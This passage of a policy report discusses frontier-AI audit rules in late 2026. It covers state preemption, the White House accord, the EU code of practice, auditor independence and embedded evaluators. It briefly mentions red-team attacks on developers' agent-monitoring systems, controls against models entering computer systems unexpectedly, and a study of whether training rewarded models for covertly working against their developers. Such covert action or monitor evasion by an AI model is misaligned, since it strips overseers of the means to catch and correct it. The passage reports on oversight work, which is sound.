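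Supporters of a ceiling want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, while only one state so far has frontier audit rules.

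The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state audit requirements and put a stricter federal one in their place for many developers. Preemption is one of the eight ways to stop a rule, but opponents normally use it to remove a requirement, so the bill only partly fits that list. A supporter of audits could reasonably accept the trade, though a future Congress or administration might weaken the federal audits after the states have lost the power to require their own.

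### Trahan's revision and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

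Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Illinois's audit requirement covers some developers that the federal bill would not cover, but the state's fines are far lower. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the Illinois audit, while one that compared them clause by clause might keep the audit and replace only the fines. CCIA's members may also see little value in a federal law that leaves the strictest state rules in place.

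Trahan had more freedom to drop the ceiling after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. The party will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced.

The new majority can hold hearings and bring a bill to the House floor, but it can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

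If Congress deadlocks, there will be no federal audit requirement, but the Illinois requirement will stay in force and other states can copy it. Until Illinois acted, deadlock suited anyone who wanted no audits at all. Supporters of audits can now refuse a federal limit on what states may require, while companies that want one national rule need Congress to pass something. This gives the companies a reason to offer concessions, though they may prefer to focus on stopping state bills.

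Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose transparency bill died after the White House letter, and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, both oppose broad preemption. At a panel on 1 December, they doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some federal progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure, perhaps with help from bodies like the International Organization for Standardization. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill and said Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits.

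### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) lists the main ones:

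- **By 31 December 2026:** each company is to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". It is also to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

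So the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for their controls. None of the deadlines is for an audit report. "Monitor model safety" could mean anything from a few weeks of queries to continuous access to the company's records, so a company could meet the December deadline with a very modest contract.

An optimist would see the accord as a first step. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California and Illinois made them compulsory, and audits could follow the same path. Auditors hired now would gain a year's experience before Illinois's requirement begins, which would weaken the trade associations' argument that too few qualified auditors exist.

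A sceptic would see the voluntary programme as a substitute for law. If all six companies have auditors, opponents of a bill can say the industry has already dealt with the problem. Something similar happened in Britain, where the four largest accounting firms separated their audit businesses without a law requiring it, and ministers later cited improved audits when they dropped the reform bill. A voluntary programme is not among the eight moves, but like a study, it can let a legislator point to progress while putting off a decision.

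OpenAI's conduct fits the optimistic reading somewhat better, because it has supported compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress. The White House gives more reason for suspicion, because it has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws and has not proposed a binding audit. Companies could also use the accord to prepare for audits while politicians use it to avoid requiring them. Clearer evidence will come in 2027, when the companies must decide whether to publish their auditors' findings.

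### The European code of practice

The European Union already has a binding law on the largest models, so the dispute there has been about how much outside evaluation the law involves. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It does not require outside evaluators. Whether to use them was left to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

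Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. The first two drafts, in November and December 2024, gave outside experts a role but left much of the detail open. The third, in March 2025, was more definite and, with some exceptions, asked developers to obtain an independent external assessment of systemic risks, including tests of the model, before release.

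Technology companies argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. CCIA's European office complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. Critics of the companies wanted compulsory outside testing of every model with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the Commission had given developers special workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had much less access. Developers had technical knowledge the drafters needed, so the workshops alone don't show that lobbying changed the text.

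The final code, published in July 2025, kept outside evaluators but narrowed their task from assessing systemic risk to evaluating the model. It also lets a developer do without them in two situations:

1. The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that already meets the code's conditions for comparison.
2. The developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

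The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on models such as a smaller version of an existing one, but the developer initially judges whether the two are similar enough. The second deals with the same shortage of evaluators that American trade associations complained about. Illinois responded by delaying its audits, whereas the European code excuses the developer. A company that offered low fees or poor access might qualify because nobody suitable applied. It would still have to justify the lack of outside evaluators to the Commission and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

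The code provides for less outside scrutiny than its third draft did, though still more than the Act does. This weakening took place in a technical document that few voters would ever read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies outside the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

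Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when a developer's information is not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including access to its source code, which Google had argued against in 2021. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

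None of the eight moves resembles this power, which strengthens oversight and doesn't depend on an auditor the developer has chosen. But the Commission decides when to use it and need not evaluate any particular model, whereas Illinois requires audits every year. Each evaluation will also need scarce experts.

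## Who controls the auditor once an audit is required?

From 2028, a large AI developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, provide the records and publish the report. Each of these roles gives the developer influence over the auditor, and a developer that uses this influence well can make an audit worthless without getting the law changed.

### Choice, payment, access and publication

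Who chooses the auditor matters because some auditors are stricter than others. Suppose a developer has skipped some of the safety tests it promised, and the three firms offering to audit it have a 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance of reporting the omission. If an official picked a firm at random, the chance would be 50 per cent. A developer that knows the firms' reputations can cut it to 20 per cent by hiring the most lenient one, without bribing anyone. The stricter firms will see who got the work, which gives them a reason to become more lenient.

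Developers pay their own auditors, as in company audits, where the prospect of future fees can keep an auditor quiet. A law can forbid a developer to pay more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC (2026), asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

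The access a developer grants can determine an audit's result before the work begins. The first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR would have led it to a misleading account of the Hugging Face attack, although nobody had forged anything. A developer can also provide records late, or without anyone who can explain them.

If the auditor still finds a serious fault, the developer may be able to delay the report, summarise it favourably or black out the evidence. Blacking out the evidence leaves readers with an accusation that the developer can easily dispute.

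Removing one of the developer's means of controlling an auditor may not help much if the developer keeps the others. For example, an evaluator that accepts no money from the developer still needs the developer to grant it access.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

The earliest evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The law sets no passing score, so audits put pressure on employers mainly because the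 results are published.

Employers can avoid the audit requirement before they choose an auditor. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

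In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the other cases, in which an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had decided it wasn't covered.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the responsible city department received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

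Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation was at most $500. Illinois has much larger fines, and its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave less room for interpretation. But officials will depend largely on developers to disclose how much computing power they used.

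### Who evaluates AI models in late 2026

The organisations with the most experience of evaluating frontier models are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Other evaluators include Transluce and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The large consulting company Accenture has also entered the field.

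METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Developers therefore can't influence METR by withholding payment, but they can still do so by withholding access. The policy is also hard to extend to legally required audits, because a state can't count on donors to fund an audit of every large developer every year.

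METR has published findings that developers might not have welcomed. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and a Redwood Research employee took part in the OpenAI exercise. But METR's independence has limits. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence about automated research, and METR acknowledges in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

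### How far the pledges have got

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside his company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it has said publicly that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, much as an accounting firm with a large consulting contract would not have met Arthur Levitt's.

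Anthropic later gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. It gave up the right to block METR's reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a removal. This level of access is a large change from the end of 2025, when most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

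METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo is to have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It will receive unreleased models, training data and monitoring records to help it investigate questions including whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers.

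OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

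Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. The White House accord doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't define how qualified or independent auditors must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Her description of the gap is accurate, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain business from stricter standards.

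### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's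 commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. In its statement, printed at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models. In an earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it accused the three of mishandling information "outside established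 company procedures".

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they received no details. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but so far it has not. METR published its criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring system two weeks later, and OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR in November.

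Whichever account is right, other employees who don't know what they may disclose will probably tell an auditor less. Auditors learn which records to request partly by talking to staff. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Anthropic has reduced this uncertainty by encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

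Developers need some rules about confidential information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A written list of what employees may share with an evaluator would protect both sides better than a general duty of care that managers interpret afterwards.

### What Illinois and California require

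In May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that he saw nothing in SB 315 to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments later that month added rules on who could conduct the audits. In September, California enacted two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

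| | SB 315 (Illinois) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | A public register of AI auditors by 2029 | Criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The auditee may pay reasonable fees | The auditee may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
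| Forbidden ties | A financial interest of either party in the other | Any interest or relationship likely to impair independence, and auditing one's own work | Dependence on the auditee's management or operations, or control by the auditee |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right of access, but the report must describe important gaps | No right of access |
| Who receives the report | The public and officials, with redactions | The auditee | The law sets no rule for individual audit reports |

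The Illinois column follows the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the signed law kept the ban on auditors having a financial interest in the developer and the 30-day publication deadline.

The Senate text doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and similar stakes, a consulting company with a large contract could audit its own client. If it covers any substantial business relationship, Accenture probably couldn't audit Anthropic. The text also allows a developer to keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace it after a critical report.

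The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make leaks less likely, but they make it harder for auditors to prove later what they saw. The auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, which would help readers notice a superficial audit.

The publication requirement is weaker. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can. Even the attorney general and the emergency management agency receive a redacted copy. The audit clause doesn't require the developer to give them an unredacted one, though the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because the text exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

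California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits auditors from negotiating for a job with the auditee during an audit. It also bars people from working on an audit if they worked for the auditee on the subject of that audit in the previous 12 months. Accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards.

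An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The signed law lets them join the developer as soon as the audit ends. A longer ban would discourage some experts from becoming auditors, since developers are the main employers in the field.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the 2025 version of the bill partly because AI auditing had no framework for auditors' professional conduct. The objection was odd because the bill would create such a framework, but the association was also worried about other bills that would make audits compulsory.

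As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their models. By June 2026, lawmakers had replaced that with a state commission that would publish safety standards for auditors to use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the protection. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", with advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

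Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Newsom signed them. Their support is weaker evidence that they are enthusiastic about outside checks than their support in Illinois, because the California laws require very little of them.

### Assigning auditors and pooling fees

A state could stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors by copying the system that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, where plants received randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool. A small levy on developers could fund the pool. If ten developers had combined revenue of $200 billion and each audit cost $3 million, a levy of 0.015 per cent of revenue would pay for one audit of each developer.

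Finding the auditors would be harder. If five organisations were qualified, but two had business with the developer and a third had no spare staff, a lottery would choose between the remaining two. The developer could easily build good relationships with both. The organisation chosen might also know a lot about biological weapons and little about computer security. A state could reduce this mismatch by assembling a team from several organisations, though this would use up scarce experts faster.

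The developer would still control access, and it would have to admit people it had not vetted. The agency could let the developer object to an auditor on stated security grounds, but the agency would decide the objection. Officials could also underfund the system by setting the levy too low, much as the SEC can cut the PCAOB's budget.

### Rotation and repeat checks

Rotating auditors reduces the developer's financial leverage by limiting the future fees an auditor could lose, but the developer still picks the successor. If only two organisations can do the work, each can expect the client back after the other's turn, so neither gains much independence. Each change would also lose knowledge of the client. For example, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and a new team would have to start from the beginning. Replacing only the lead auditor would preserve more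 of that knowledge.

Repeat checks by a regulator leave the developer's influence over its auditor in place but make it riskier for the auditor to give in. They work less well when each auditor has few clients. If the regulator re-examines a random fifth of audits, a dishonest auditor with ten clients has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one check in a year. With two clients, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The regulator could instead repeat part of every audit, such as a random fifth of the model tests and interviews.

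Checking an auditor's work by repeating it requires a second group of experts with the same access, and in a small field they will often know the people they are checking. Government institutes that already test models might be the best candidates. Tests are easier to repeat than judgements, so these checks would be better at catching invented results than at catching undemanding standards.

### Licensing auditors

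Licensing auditors limits a developer's power to choose who audits it, because the developer can hire only auditors that the government has approved. It also means that an auditor can lose its licence as well as a client. An auditor with six clients might approve one developer's poor safety work to keep that developer's fee, but not if it risked losing the right to audit the other five.

AB 1405 provides a weak version of this. Auditors must describe their methods and qualifications to join California's register, but they don't have to pass an exam, and the state expressly declines to endorse them. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations'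 *AB 1405* (2025).

Strict licensing requirements would protect the public better but might leave only two or three auditors. Those auditors could charge high fees, or refuse unwelcome terms as the credit-rating agencies did in 2010. A regulator would also hesitate to suspend one of them. A provisional licence for narrower work, such as checking security records, would let new organisations gain experience without certifying a whole company.

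### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one regulator but could choose which. Regulators would compete to find cheaper or less intrusive ways of meeting the government's targets, and could pay salaries that attract technical experts. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the developers buying these services.

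This proposal lets developers choose and pay their regulators, and relies on the government to withdraw the licences of lenient ones. To do that, the government has to measure results. Officials can count accidents for a common product, but catastrophes are too rare for this. If a lenient regulator doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 2 per cent, it would still have an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one (0.98¹⁰), compared with 90 per cent for a strict regulator. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record. Officials would have to inspect the regulators' work instead, which takes many of the same experts the market was supposed to reduce the need for.

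Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined a government-authorised private body and met its standards would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection might attract developers that would fight a compulsory audit. But it would also make certification by a lenient body more valuable, and remove some of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers to be careful. The first version of SB 813 offered a similar exchange, but the signed law does not.

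Europe's notified bodies show what can go wrong when manufacturers choose among private certifiers. Supporters of regulatory markets could blame European governments for supervising those bodies badly, but an AI regulator would have even less evidence to use in supervising auditors.

### Protecting people who talk

Whistleblower protection weakens a developer's control over what an auditor can see and publish, because an employee can tell the auditor what is missing from the records, or tell officials what the developer cut from a report. It also takes very little of the experts' time.

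From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Safety staff can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. Anonymity may offer little protection in a team of five, where managers can guess who knew about a particular test.

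These channels were not designed for conversations like Korbak's with METR. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to officials or to managers who can act on them, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor has broken the rules, which is different from reporting danger at the client. Legislators could extend protection to anyone who answers an official auditor's questions in good faith, and require a developer that punishes such a person to prove it had another reason.

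That would still allow dismissal for real leaks. It would not help someone who worries more about getting their next job than keeping their present one. Auditors could partly protect such people by requesting whole categories of documents, so a request does not reveal who suggested it.
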